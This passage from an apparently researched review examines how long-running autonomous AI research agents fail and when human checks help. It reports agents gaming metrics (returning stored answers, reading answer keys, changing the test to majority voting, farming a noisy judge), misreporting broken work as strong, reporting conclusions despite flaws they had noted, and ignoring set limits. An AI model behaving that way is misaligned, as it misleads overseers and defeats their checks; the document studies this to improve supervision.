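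Progress levelled off after about nine hours. When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best attempt at each task another 12 hours and $10, the agent spent much of the extra time on retries and did no better. In a separate test, they told the agent the core idea of the withheld method at the start. The share of completed sub-tasks rose to 56%, but the scores still fell short of the baselines. They concluded that carrying out an idea was a bigger obstacle than finding one. In the one successful attempt, which beat the published method, the agent kept track of its results and made targeted changes.

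ResearchGym appeared in February 2026 and tested models that are now several generations old. Newer models handle the engineering far better. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers then graded the agents' results as if reviewing for a conference, and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

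Poor decisions early in the runs caused most of the problems. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, on the basis of small tests, and spent most of the remaining time documenting a negative result. An AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than starting again with a new approach. They also ignored explicit limits on length and rules on how long to explore. That looks like the reverse of Arcadia's third run, where the original instruction was the one that persisted. Perhaps agents in long runs tend to keep pursuing the main objective but gradually stop following the conditions attached to it.

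Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions using their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. But the scores were low enough that a modest bias would not have changed the outcome, and a rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness reproduced most of the failures.

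A much larger collection of logs also points to judgment as the main problem. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorted the failures in 800 unattended runs into 45 patterns. The runs covered 100 tasks and eight pairings of model and harness. Crashes and other engineering faults made up only 7.9% of the failures. In the most common pattern, which appeared in 82.5% of the runs, the agent found a critical flaw in its own work, wrote it down and then reported the conclusion unchanged. An AI judge assigned the labels, and the paper treats those for this group of patterns as less certain than the others. Even if the true figure is much lower, a supervisor can use the finding by reading the agent's self-criticism first, since the agent may already have described the flaw there.

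### What an earlier check could have changed

None of these studies ran the same tasks with and without supervision. A log can show when the first sign of trouble appeared, but not whether a person would have noticed it or whether stepping in would have improved the research. Published logs may also be unrepresentative, since people have more reason to write up a strange run than an ordinary one.

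*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, is the largest study of unattended research so far. In it, 936 agents in 35 human-run laboratories produced 936 studies over twelve weeks. According to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), an account of the preprint, people supplied the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code, debug or edit papers. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents "still need human guidance". The evidence for that is a comparison with papers by humans, which again does not measure how much guidance would have improved the agents' work.

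*SearchAuditor* (2026) estimates how much compute is wasted by agents that answer questions by searching for information. After the critical error, they made 16.7 further tool calls on average, which wasted nearly half of their compute. The earlier formula similarly assumes that a derailment ruins half an interval on average. Research runs last much longer than these searches, so the same fraction amounts to more wasted compute.

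Whether a check could have recovered that compute depends on the kind of failure. Wasted time is usually the easiest to catch, followed by score-chasing and then a narrow search. Silent errors in the experiments are the hardest.

### Wasted time and compute

In one ResearchGym run, Claude Code spent hours waiting for a training job that had crashed. The log file stopped changing at 12:57 p.m., and the agent checked it at least six times that evening, the last time at 10:13 p.m. It noticed that the timestamp was stuck but decided that the output was probably waiting in a buffer. In another run, the agent mistook empty logs for a sign of failure and cancelled three jobs after 52 minutes.

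A person could have seen within seconds that a file had not changed since lunchtime, and a short script could have sent an alert without anyone watching. Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi (2026) describe a similarly simple fix in *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems*. Their agents at Nokia Bell Labs were trying to improve a system that matches telecom fault reports to documents that resolve them. The agents often went idle, repeated experiments or left GPU memory unused, and telling them to "never stop" did not work reliably. The researchers replaced that instruction with a few lines of code that restarted the agent whenever it exited. Safdar and Saadeldin's architecture-research agent sometimes mistook queued jobs for running ones or tried to train on a shared login machine. They could fix each problem, usually by editing the instructions, but only after it had appeared.

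Poor allocation of effort takes slightly more reading to spot. Fei and colleagues describe an agent whose score was the average of its scores on six sub-problems. The agent correctly identified one sub-problem, with a score of −12.1, as the main drag on the average, but then improved a different one, on which it was already ahead of the reference. The average rose only from −2.03 to −1.96, and the agent made no further progress. A supervisor who looked at the six scores could have seen that the agent was working on the wrong sub-problem.

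Budgets are just as easy to monitor. Both Opus 4.8 agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although neither had produced a paper that its own reviewer would accept. GPT-5.6 Sol spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Someone checking once a day would have caught both problems.

### Chasing the proxy metric

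Score-chasing is harder to detect because the number people usually watch looks healthy. The supervisor has to open the submissions to see it. At Arcadia, three near-identical entries in a row would have revealed the farming, within the first hours in the case of the third run.

Some shortcuts are visible only in the code. One agent in Fei and colleagues' collection had to learn from data how to solve a family of equations. It found the exact solution to one of them in the task's README file, submitted that formula and never opened the training data. Another had to search for the best design of a quantum error-correction scheme. Its program contained a real search, but returned a stored answer unless someone changed a setting. The agent had described this in the code's documentation, so anyone reading the code would have found it quickly, but a supervisor who saw only the score would have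 missed it.

Removing the metric does not reliably solve the problem, despite Arcadia's experience with backdoors. Most of Fei and colleagues' tasks had no built-in score, yet in 68% of all runs the agent measured something other than what the task required, often because the substitute was easier to achieve.

Long runs against a metric can also succeed. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude develop training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. The agents had to improve on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities. Anthropic's summary, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap, depending on the misbehaviour. In one run on deception, Claude made more than 150 attempts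 and closed 82% of the gap.

The Arcadia workers made about as many attempts on a blog post that hardly changed. The difference is most likely due to the quality of the measurement, since several established benchmarks are harder to satisfy by luck than one noisy judge. A researcher with such benchmarks can wait longer between checks. With a single noisy judge, it makes sense to read a sample of submissions in the first hour, before the workers have learned how to exploit the judge.

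### Stuck in a narrow search

The telecom study is the clearest example of agents spending their effort on too narrow a range of methods. Min and colleagues ran eight campaigns with different models and team sizes. The best system the agents produced put a correct document first for 34% of queries, compared with 20% for a similar single model designed by people and 38% for the company's best system. The company's system combined several models, used a language model to create extra training data, and re-ranked its results. No agent tried any of these techniques, even in the campaigns where the documentation described them.

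Running more experiments did not help either. The winning campaign ran 17, while a team of agents that ran 132 reached only 27%. The agents tended to adjust numbers arbitrarily, for example by raising the maximum document length from 256 to 384 tokens without checking how long the documents were.

Agents on other tasks behaved similarly. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs on one ResearchGym task and found the same basic recipe under different names. Maier reports that, in controlled trials within the 936-agent study, showing agents each other's scores made them crowd around an early leader. The preprint also compared the agents' 125 core studies with 166 conference papers on continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without erasing old ones. About 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared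 with 20% of the agents' studies.

A supervisor would notice the repetition after a handful of experiments, but would also have to know what is missing. Fei and colleagues point out that if an agent never considers a second hypothesis, nothing in the log records its absence. The telecom agents disregarded their documentation, which suggests that a supervisor may have to require an alternative rather than just mention it. When Safdar and Saadeldin told their agent to cite a paper for each idea or label the idea as its own extrapolation, its proposals shifted noticeably away from small configuration changes. The same agent became cautious after its first bold experiment failed, and they believe it would have stayed that way without outside prompting.

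The timing of checks matters more for this failure than for the others. In the runs that Kirgis and colleagues studied, both agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, so a review on the last day could only have criticised the paper. One agent chose its method at five hours, and a check then would have come in time. But the method had just produced some encouraging results, and a busy supervisor might well have approved it. It would have been more useful for the supervisor to ask about the two methods that the agent had planned to test and then dropped.

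### Silent experimental errors

An experiment can finish and produce a plausible number but still be worthless. In one ResearchGym run, the agent was supposed to train a system on artificial experience from a generator, but the store meant to hold that experience was empty at every checkpoint. The agent still described its pipeline as being in a "strong state" when its average score was about 17, against a baseline of 3,395. In the 936-agent study, some agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when it refuses excess requests, and presented them as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

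More frequent reading would catch some of these errors, but many do not show in the text. Fei and colleagues found that in 72% of runs, the code did not match the method in the report. The evidence was in the agent's own files, but finding it required comparing the code with the report.

The agents in the 936-agent study ran their own journal, which provides a rough test of how well referees can find errors by reading alone. AI referees who saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions mentioned the limitation. An agent editor also turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the original data. Running the code showed which criticisms changed the results, and the referees' severity ratings were only a rough guide to this. Of the 156 criticisms they had called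 major, 77 overturned the main conclusion of the study under review, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones.

These referees were language models, many from the same model families as the agents they reviewed, so they shared those agents' blind spots. A human expert might read more shrewdly, but someone who skims an hourly summary also sees only text, and checking every half hour would not give them any more access to the data. The time for the extra checks would be better spent rerunning one headline result from the saved files.

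Such a test need not involve much human work. While the journal's referees were unavailable, its agent editor read the code of three submissions and found within 15 minutes that none of it matched the papers' claims. One program looked up the answer key, and another overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. The editor posted a warning, and 100 seconds later another agent audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it and withdrew the paper. Without the leaked answers, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

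## Case reports of long runs with a few human interventions

Researchers on four projects from 2026 recorded what they told their agents during long runs and how the work changed afterwards. None repeated a run without the interventions, so an improvement that followed a prompt may have had another cause.

### Fifty experiments and a five-minute conversation

Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* reports that a short conversation led to more progress than eight hours of unattended work did. The study used Karpathy's autoresearch loop to fine-tune a small language model. Prolific recruits people for online studies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that human input matters, but it has released the ratings behind its results.

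The training data were pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labelled. Training was meant to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The metric was the share of held-out pairs on which training had shifted the model towards the better answer. An untrained model has not shifted either way, so it scores 0.500 by definition. A score below 0.500 means training shifted the model towards the worse answer more often than towards the better one.

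Claude Opus 4.7 ran 50 experiments of about ten minutes each, five of which failed because of errors in the harness. It began with learning rates, then tried variations of the training objective, random noise in the model's inputs, and optimiser settings. Experiment 18 scored 0.508, the only result above 0.500, but the loop accepted it after a single run. When the agent tried to recover that result in experiment 29, it got 0.454. Its final recipe scored 0.492, which was worse than the unchanged model on the agent's own metric.

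A researcher then opened a Claude Code session with the same model, gave it the results and commit history, and asked it to review the 50 experiments and propose something the loop had not explored. Within minutes, Claude suggested two changes. One was LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The other was to train only on pairs in which the better answer had won by a clear margin. With both changes, the score was 0.628. Without further prompting, Claude then doubled the LoRA rank, which sets the number of added weights, and reached 0.648. The researcher had spent about five minutes writing the prompt and briefly looking at the proposals.

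Prolific then asked 305 people to make a total of 1,507 blind comparisons between answers from five models. Two recipes from the unattended run won 52.7% and 52.1% of their comparisons with the untrained model, which is indistinguishable from chance. The two steered recipes won 66.4% (95% confidence interval 58–74%) and 59.7% (51–68%). Both steered recipes also placed ahead of both unattended ones in a ranking based on all the pairings.

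Raters liked the smaller LoRA recipe best overall, although the larger one scored higher on the metric. The two were statistically tied when compared directly, so this is weak evidence that the metric is flawed. But Prolific's accompanying technical report, *When does an AI metric agree with humans?*, offers a plausible reason for a mismatch. The labels came from GPT-4, which tends to favour long and heavily structured answers. Raters chose the lower-scoring model in 60% of comparisons on emotional tone but only 29% of those on personal advice.

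Prolific concludes that the agent was capable of finding the better recipe but that the loop never made it pause and reconsider its approach. The log supports this. After experiment 10, the agent wrote that it should next explore the optimiser, the batch shape, LoRA or input noise. It tried the other three but never returned to LoRA in the remaining 40 experiments, which took more than six hours.

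It is less clear that a person was necessary. The conversation gave the model a fresh context, a request for something new rather than the next small improvement, and a complete set of results to review. Any of these might have been enough without a human. Prolific ran the loop only once and did not vary the prompt or test a fresh session without a person. The winning recipe also combined LoRA with cleaner data, so the contribution of each is unknown.

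An earlier check could have caught a simpler problem. The best of the first five experiments scored 0.464, so a researcher could have seen within an hour that every recipe tried so far was worse than no training. That would have been a good reason to question the whole approach before adjusting its settings.

### Nine interventions in ten weeks

Safdar and Saadeldin published a complete list of the interventions in their architecture study, in which an agent ran about a hundred experiments on an image-recognition network. Standard networks of this type compare regions of an image, but this one had to compare its internal feature channels. The researchers tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, which are sets of images with 10, 100 and 1,000 categories.

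| When | What prompted it | What the researchers did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of phase 1 (CIFAR-10) | New project | Set the question, limits, budget and workflow | The first experiment raised accuracy from 69.7% to 91.1% |
| During phase 1 | The agent mishandled waiting for jobs | Told it to end its turn after submitting a job | The fault stopped |
| End of phase 1 | 29 experiments with few gains | Gave access to research papers, allowed code changes, and required a source for each idea or a label marking it as the agent's own | Accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6% over the next stage |
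| Start of phase 2 (CIFAR-100) | Larger network, harder data | Told the agent to re-tune its training settings | Some earlier choices turned out to be wrong at the new scale |
| During phase 2 | Plateau | Asked for structural ideas before changes to settings | More code changes, little gain |
| During phase 2 | The log had grown too long | Required a full reading of it and added a short synthesis | More coherent proposals, in the researchers' judgment |
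| End of phase 2 | Cautious proposals | Required bold ideas and a novelty check, and listed five example directions | The agent tried versions of all five |
| Start of phase 3 (ImageNet-1K) | Planned move to a larger benchmark | Set short screening runs and longer validation runs | 2 of 18 changes accepted; accuracy rose from 77.65% to 77.91% |
| End of phase 3 | Another plateau | Stopped the project | No further experiments |

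The intervention at the end of phase 1 looks the most successful. Before it, the agent's last 12 experiments had all failed, and the last 29 had added only 0.99 percentage points in total. The second recorded experiment after it added 0.60 points. The share of experiments that altered the network's code, rather than just its settings, rose from 5% to 76%, but some of that rise reflects the fact that the researchers had only just authorised code changes. The success rate rose only from 36% to 38%.

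The reminder to re-tune also helped. The agent had carried its old settings over to the harder dataset unchanged. Restoring two techniques that it had dropped in phase 1 produced 1.07 of the 2.03 points it gained in phase 2.

Requests for bolder ideas achieved less. The table doesn't give the exact time of the phase 2 request, but from experiment 16 of that phase the agent made 12 code changes in a row. Only two succeeded, adding 0.19 points in total. The agent had also ignored several directions named in its brief, including sparse and linear forms of attention. It tried these when the researchers put them on the list for phase 3. The sparse version lowered accuracy by 0.17 points and a linear version lowered it by 14.72. A prompt can get an agent to try a neglected idea, but Prolific may have been lucky that the idea its agent had neglected was a good one.

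The run needed more attention than the nine entries show. Safdar and Saadeldin also spent one to two hours a day during active phases watching for faults and clearing them. Over 50 active days, for example, that would total 50 to 100 hours.

### Sixteen interventions in a materials study

The agents in *MatHarness* studied copper–zinc catalysts, which are used to make methanol, to find out whether molecules attached to the surface draw zinc up or drive it down into the metal. Over several weeks, the system made 13,679 tool calls and used about 970 GPU-hours. People intervened 16 times, or about once every 855 tool calls.

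| Category | Number | What people did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial specification | 1 | Set the research question | The system planned its own protocol |
| Local correction | 3 | Assigned simulations to suitable hardware, limited which processes the agent could kill, and fixed a restart fault | The system saved each fix as a reusable skill, and none of the problems recurred |
| Method constraint | 1 | Set a limit beyond which a result counted as an artefact | Eight simulations dropped out of the analysis |
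| Goal steering | 2 | Widened the question to include the shape of the surface, and split the findings into two papers | The question stayed broader, but the two papers later became one again |
| Approval or escalation | 9 | Decided what to do at forks in the project | The system continued, changed its plan or withdrew a claim |

The nine approvals ranged from the choice of proposal to the final list of claims. People also adopted a uniform numerical setting that an automated reviewer, the Auditor, had recommended. They released compute for compute-intensive simulations and approved a test of the less intensive model that was ranking candidates. When the simulations contradicted that model, they confirmed that the system should use it only to order the queue. In several of these cases, the person was deciding on something the software had already worked out.

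The Auditor also started the most valuable correction. The draft's main claim was that formate, one of the molecules, drew zinc to the surface on one crystal face and drove it away on another. The Auditor found that the two simulations also differed in how densely formate covered the surface. A person approved moving compute from a less important calculation to a comparison at matched coverage. At low coverage, formate drew zinc up on both faces, so the claim was wrong.

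Human approval can also loosen standards. Only 21 of the 50 main simulations met the strict criterion for convergence. People agreed to accept the other 29 as best-effort results, which let the project finish with weaker evidence.

*MatHarness* separates the four technical fixes from the other 12 interventions and predicts that only the 12 will recur in future projects. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one project. The exact human contribution is also unclear, because the paper lists the restart fix and the broader question as human interventions but elsewhere attributes both to the system.

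### The same system with and without a person

Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Scientist* that fully autonomous research agents have a limited "ideation radius", meaning they search too close to where they started. If they then pursue only immediate improvements, they can end up as flexible tuners of settings. The team, from Sakana AI, built a system in which one agent proposes an idea and another tests it. Parallel workers share their conclusions, and the system checks the work against written lists of requirements, called rubrics.

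Researchers guided one project throughout. They chose to revive error diffusion, an old method of training neural networks that doesn't use backpropagation (the standard way of passing errors back through the layers). Their rubric banned hidden use of backpropagation, so a high score alone did not count as progress. The system extended the method from classifying inputs into two categories to classifying them into many. The researchers then moved the best version to simulated control tasks and added another constraint.

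Before submission, the researchers checked the code, the results and every reference. They changed a claim that the method significantly outperformed a standard one to say that it performed on par. They also removed citations that did not support the text and added the original source for error diffusion, which survives only on an archived web page. They inserted text equal to 17.5% of the draft's length and deleted 10.7% of the draft. The ALIFE 2026 conference accepted the paper as a talk, with one strong accept, one weak accept and one weak reject. The acceptance is good evidence for the combination of agent and researchers, but the researchers contributed far more than a few minutes of steering.

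The system also ran on its own. In one task, it had to improve a method that turns a document into small add-ons for a language model, so that the model can answer questions without rereading the text. Facts from different parts of a long document often interfered with each other. The agent redesigned the network and changed the training objective, but accuracy stayed at or below 51.7%. It then changed the method to merge the add-ons based on the question, which raised accuracy to 90.8%, and two smaller changes brought it to 98.0%.

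The agent changed direction without being told to, so unattended agents can sometimes leave an unproductive line of work. However, the benchmark was synthetic and had a clear score. The model also mattered, since a run with DeepSeek V4 Pro levelled off below 50%.

A person may still need to check how an agent raised its score in an unattended run. In another such task, agents had to improve a method for training a model to solve mathematics problems. In two of three runs with Kimi K3, the agent also changed the test, letting the model being trained take a majority vote over several answers instead of giving one. That raised the score without improving the training. The instructions did not require the test to stay fixed, and neither the scoring program nor the rubric flagged the change. The researchers later found it in a manual audit and excluded the affected programs. This late check was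 enough because the system had recorded every attempt.

Lange and colleagues conclude that autonomous runs are good for screening many directions with few resources, and that people can then turn the most promising ones into verified contributions. But their steered and unsteered projects addressed different problems, so the results do not show how much the steering added.

### What the useful interventions had in common

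Most of the useful interventions came when work had stalled, when the task was about to change, or when the next step was expensive. The human scientist in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) also intervenes at such points, editing or regenerating hypotheses before choosing one for the next round. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) warns that stopping too early or too often is a common failure, and recommends that the researcher and agent agree on goals and boundaries before a long run.

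Counting consecutive failures can detect some stalls. In phase 1 of the architecture study, the agent's success rate was 36%. At that rate, any given eight experiments would all fail only about 3% of the time, so an alarm after eight failures in a row could have alerted the researchers four experiments before they acted. Earlier in the same phase, though, an alarm after five failures would have interrupted the agent too soon, because seven failures in a row came just before the best result of the plateau, a gain of 0.68 points.

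The people who intervened rarely gave the agent a solution. They were more successful when they gave it new information, questioned an old assumption, or required it to consider a different kind of idea. Their technically specific instructions usually set a limit or a test of validity, such as the ban on hidden backpropagation. Simply asking the agent to be bolder produced more varied experiments but little improvement.

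Most of the messages were short, but deciding what to say could take much longer. Prolific kept the whole exchange to five minutes because Claude reviewed the 50 experiments and the researcher only had to look at its proposals. In the architecture study, a few sentences added to the brief came from weeks of daily observation. Those sentences stayed in the agent's instructions, and the technical fixes in *MatHarness* stayed in its library of skills, so nobody had to repeat either.

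### Whether a timed self-review could replace the prompt

The prompt in the autoresearch study was so generic that a script could have sent it. Prolific recommends building such a prompt into long runs, to be sent every few experiments or whenever progress stalls. It calls testing whether this works the obvious next experiment.

*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "heartbeat" that prompts agents to take notes after each attempt and to organise them periodically. If an agent goes several rounds without improvement, the heartbeat prompts it to decide whether to continue, revise its strategy or try another line of search. In a comparison with three other search methods, *CORAL* achieved the best final score on all 11 tasks. It typically needed 5 to 20 evaluations, while the others needed 60 to 100. But it also gave the agents a shared memory and more freedom than the other methods,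 so the comparison does not show how much the prompts contributed.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a stricter routine. Every 50 time steps, each established agent must review its own work as if it were an external human researcher. The prompt tells the agent to address itself as "you", not to justify or sugarcoat what it has done, and not to use the review to work on the task.

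Other evidence suggests that agents can recognise a problem without acting on it. Near the end of the architecture study, the agent wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family" and then proposed another variation on the same design. The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied kept getting negative AI reviews. They could have handed the question to subagents that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely used subagents to start again. The requirement to produce a paper may have encouraged the two agents to carry on.

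In all three cases, and in the autoresearch log, the agent had written down at least part of the right diagnosis, so a self-review that only produces more notes is unlikely to help much. The review probably has to determine what the agent does next. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest requiring the agent to try a new mechanism at fixed intervals, even if it thinks the mechanism is very unlikely to succeed. A harness could enforce this by rejecting any proposal that repeats a recent type of change.

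A fresh context may also help. Lange and colleagues include an option to archive the workers' histories and notes at regular intervals and carry only the best program forward, so that earlier reasoning does not bias later ideas. One of the Arcadia workers returned to real research after restarting with an empty context, but only for a while.

Self-review is more limited when the agent lacks a fact or shares a blind spot with its reviewer. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) advises pairing self-review with an external check, such as a test the agent can run or a separate model with different biases. A scheduled review can recover an idea the agent has forgotten, but the researcher still has to supply any requirements that only they know.

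The missing test could start from the log of the same 50 experiments and continue in four ways: with no prompt, with a scripted prompt in the existing context, with the same scripted prompt in a fresh session, and with a prompt from a researcher who has read the log. Running each version ten times, with ten further experiments per run, would take only about 67 hours on one GPU. If the scripted prompt in a fresh session worked as well as the researcher's prompt, the five minutes of human time would have been unnecessary for this task.

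## Experiments that vary when and how often people step in

Three studies published between May and July 2026 compared runs with different amounts or timing of human input, which the case reports had not done. They varied the project stage or conversation turn at which people gave input, rather than the hours between checks, so they are more useful for deciding at what point to check than for deciding how often.

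### Seven schedules for one system

*AutoResearchClaw* contains the most detailed comparison. Its system takes a research idea through 23 stages, from setting the scope to verifying the citations in the finished paper. Agents with assigned roles, such as pragmatist and contrarian, debate the hypotheses and later the results. When an experiment fails, the system repairs it, adjusts it or goes back to the hypotheses. It also records measured values and does not report numbers that no experiment produced.

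The team ran this system on ten machine-learning topics under seven schedules of human input, or 70 runs in total. Each topic was a comparison of standard methods small enough to run in under ten minutes on one processor core. Each finished paper received a quality score from 1 to 10, and a score of 5 or more counted as acceptance. The last column below shows the number of accepted papers out of all ten topics.

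| Schedule | Stages with human input | Valid papers | Mean quality | Accepted, as published | Accepted, out of 10 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 25% | 2 |
| Three gates | 3 (literature screening, experiment design, final quality gate) | 10 | 5.03 | 50% | 5 |
| Six chosen points | 6 (the three gates, plus hypotheses, result analysis and paper draft) | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
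| Phase boundaries | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50% | 5 |
| Early only | 3 (literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design) | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Late only | 3 (result analysis, paper draft, final quality gate) | 6 | 5.08 | 50% | 3 |

The paper concludes that input at a few important decisions "consistently outperforms" both full autonomy and approval at every stage. The six-point schedule got the best scores, but ten topics are too few to show that it would do so consistently.

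### How much ten topics can show

The published acceptance rates leave out the 13 runs that failed to produce a valid paper. The six-point schedule's 87.5% is seven acceptances out of eight valid papers, and its other two topics produced no valid paper. Counting all ten topics, it had seven acceptances, and the next best schedules had five each.

The mean scores have the same problem. If failed runs get the lowest mark, 1, the six-point mean falls from 7.3 to 6.0. The every-stage mean stays at 5.2 because all of its runs produced papers, so the gap shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.8. The late-only mean drops from 5.1 to 3.4, the same as with no intervention.

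A difference of two topics could also easily be luck. If two schedules were equally good and had 12 acceptances between them, chance alone would produce a gap of two or more about 65% of the time. The gap between the six-point schedule and no intervention, seven acceptances against two, is stronger evidence, since chance would produce a gap that large only about 7% of the time. Comparing the schedules topic by topic would be a more sensitive test, but the paper reports only averages. On topics where both schedules produced a valid paper, the six-point schedule beat no intervention by an average of 3.21 points and the every-stage schedule by 2.16. Reliably telling a true acceptance rate of 70% from one of 50% would take about 90 topics per schedule.

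The late-only runs give a rough idea of how much chance affected the results. They received their first human input at stage 14, after the experiments had finished, so until then they had received no more help than the unattended runs. Of the study's 13 failures, 11 happened at stage 17, where the system refused to draft a paper because the earlier stages had left it without usable measurements. Yet four late-only runs failed, compared with two unattended runs. Unless the advice at stage 14 made things worse, that difference is due to chance, and it is as large as the gap between the best schedule and the runners-up.

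A larger comparison in the same paper found a smaller benefit. Across 25 topics, two AI reviewers graded the code, its execution and the analysis of the results on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall score was 0.596 with no intervention and 0.648 with the six-point schedule. Execution barely improved, from 0.562 to 0.578, while analysis rose from 0.442 to 0.523 and accounted for nearly four-fifths of the overall gain. Human input seems to have helped the system interpret its experiments much more than run them.

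Rerunning the system without human input may achieve some of the same benefit. In a separate test on the same ten topics, the team ran the unattended system three times per topic and kept the best paper. These papers' mean score was 5.62, higher than with three gates or with input at every stage, although only three papers scored high enough for acceptance. The paper warns against comparing these figures directly with the single runs, and choosing the best of three scores partly selects for lucky ones. But each run costs only $3 to $15 in model use, so two extra runs cost at most $30, less than one 15-minute check by the $150-an-hour researcher in the earlier example.

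### Scripts in place of researchers

In the seven-schedule experiment, the team scripted expert interventions and inserted them at the stages each schedule covered, with no live researcher taking part. The experiment therefore could not measure the main reasons to avoid frequent checks in practice: they take people's time, and the people checking can grow tired or lose track of the project.

The schedules may also have differed in more than timing. According to the main text, every schedule received the same material at the stages it covered. If so, the every-stage schedule received everything that the six-point schedule did, plus input at 17 other stages. The papers produced under it should have been about as good, yet they scored two points lower. The paper attributes this to approvals at unimportant stages, which "add noise without information", but a bare approval seems unlikely to do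 so much damage. The appendix describes the six-point input as "full intervention" and the every-stage input as mostly approvals, so the every-stage schedule may have received less substantial advice. In that case, the difference in scores could reflect the content of the input as well as its frequency.

An audit of the papers' formatting suggests that people gave approvals without reading much. In all 20 audited outputs from the unattended and every-stage schedules, the abstract appeared before the title, and in 17 the system had turned image captions into section headings. Anyone who looked at the finished pages would have noticed both faults. The results from the every-stage schedule are therefore weak evidence against close steering.

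The number of interventions is also uncertain. The paper's table lists 6 for the six-point schedule and 23 for the every-stage one, but the text gives 19 and 29. The six-point schedule also let the system pause for help when it was unsure (covered in the next section), and those pauses may account for the higher figure. If 19 is right, the six-point schedule, which performed best, involved more interventions than any other except the every-stage one, so its success is little evidence for infrequent checks.

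The scoring may also favor some schedules. In the one topic the paper describes in detail, the scores come from stage 20, the system's own quality gate. At least four of the seven schedules also supply human input at that stage, which may have helped their papers satisfy the gate. The two schedules that definitely lacked such input, no intervention and early only, had the lowest mean scores. A paper can also score well despite serious faults. When the team switched off the protection against invented numbers, acceptances in the unattended system rose from three to five, but three of those five papers contained values that no experiment had produced.

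### Why early and late input fix different faults

The argument for human input at both the start and end of a project depends more on how research goes wrong than on the acceptance rates. Early input can make an experiment feasible. On one topic, the system had planned 240 combinations of conditions, more than it could run, and guidance at the design stage cut these to 60 and specified suitable statistical tests. But the system can still overstate the results of a well-designed experiment, and the schedule with only early input led to just three acceptances.

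Late input can make the claims match the measurements. According to the paper, the late-only schedule produced some of the strongest individual papers, but it could not help runs whose experiments had produced nothing. Missing software libraries, datasets that would not load and overambitious designs had ruined those runs before the first human input arrived.

The most instructive topic was cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will perform on new data by training it on part of the available data, testing it on the rest, and repeating this with different splits. The system had to find out which way of splitting works best for choosing between models when data are scarce.

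Without intervention, the system tested eight strategies and got identical results for all of them, with zero bias and zero variance. It then wrote a complete paper about them, which scored 4.0. The protection against invented numbers did not help, because the zeros were real measurements. The system's checker had flagged the identical conditions and zero variance, but the run continued.

With the six-point schedule, the scripted expert told the system to make sure the strategies gave different results. The expert also told it to fit the slowest strategy, which trains a new model for every data point, into the time available, and to claim only what was in the logs. This time the system compared nine procedures, found differences between them and stated the limits of the evidence. The paper scored 8.0.

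Advice at the writing stage could not have fixed the first version, because all eight results were identical. A person would have had to check the design or the raw results while there was still time to rerun the experiment. Checking the results would have been easy, because anyone who opened the file would have seen a column of zeros.

The human contribution is probably smaller than the four-point gap suggests. In the successful run, the debating agents had also questioned whether the design could detect meaningful differences and whether the slowest strategy would finish in time. The scripted advice fits the failure so closely that whoever wrote it may have already seen the failure happen. A researcher checking a new project would not have that advantage. The system had found the flaw but carried on, as in many of the 800 unattended runs that Fei and colleagues studied. A rule that stopped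 the run whenever the checker found identical conditions would have caught the fault without human input.

### Simulated partners and old models

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested human participation on a wider range of work, with 397 tasks in customer service, coding, research and bargaining. It defines five levels of participation. The agent works alone at level 1 and asks for input only at key points at level 2. At level 3 the human and agent are equal partners, at level 4 the human leads, and at level 5 the human drives the work while the agent assists.

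The experiments covered levels 1, 3 and 4. At level 3, the agent could ask for information, feedback or approval, and the human mainly responded to its requests. At level 4, the human also sent one prepared message at a fixed turn, whatever the agent was doing.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model now far behind the best ones, simulated the humans and judged the results. It was also the agent in the main comparison. Real people reviewed a sample of the scenarios for realism but did not take part in the tasks.

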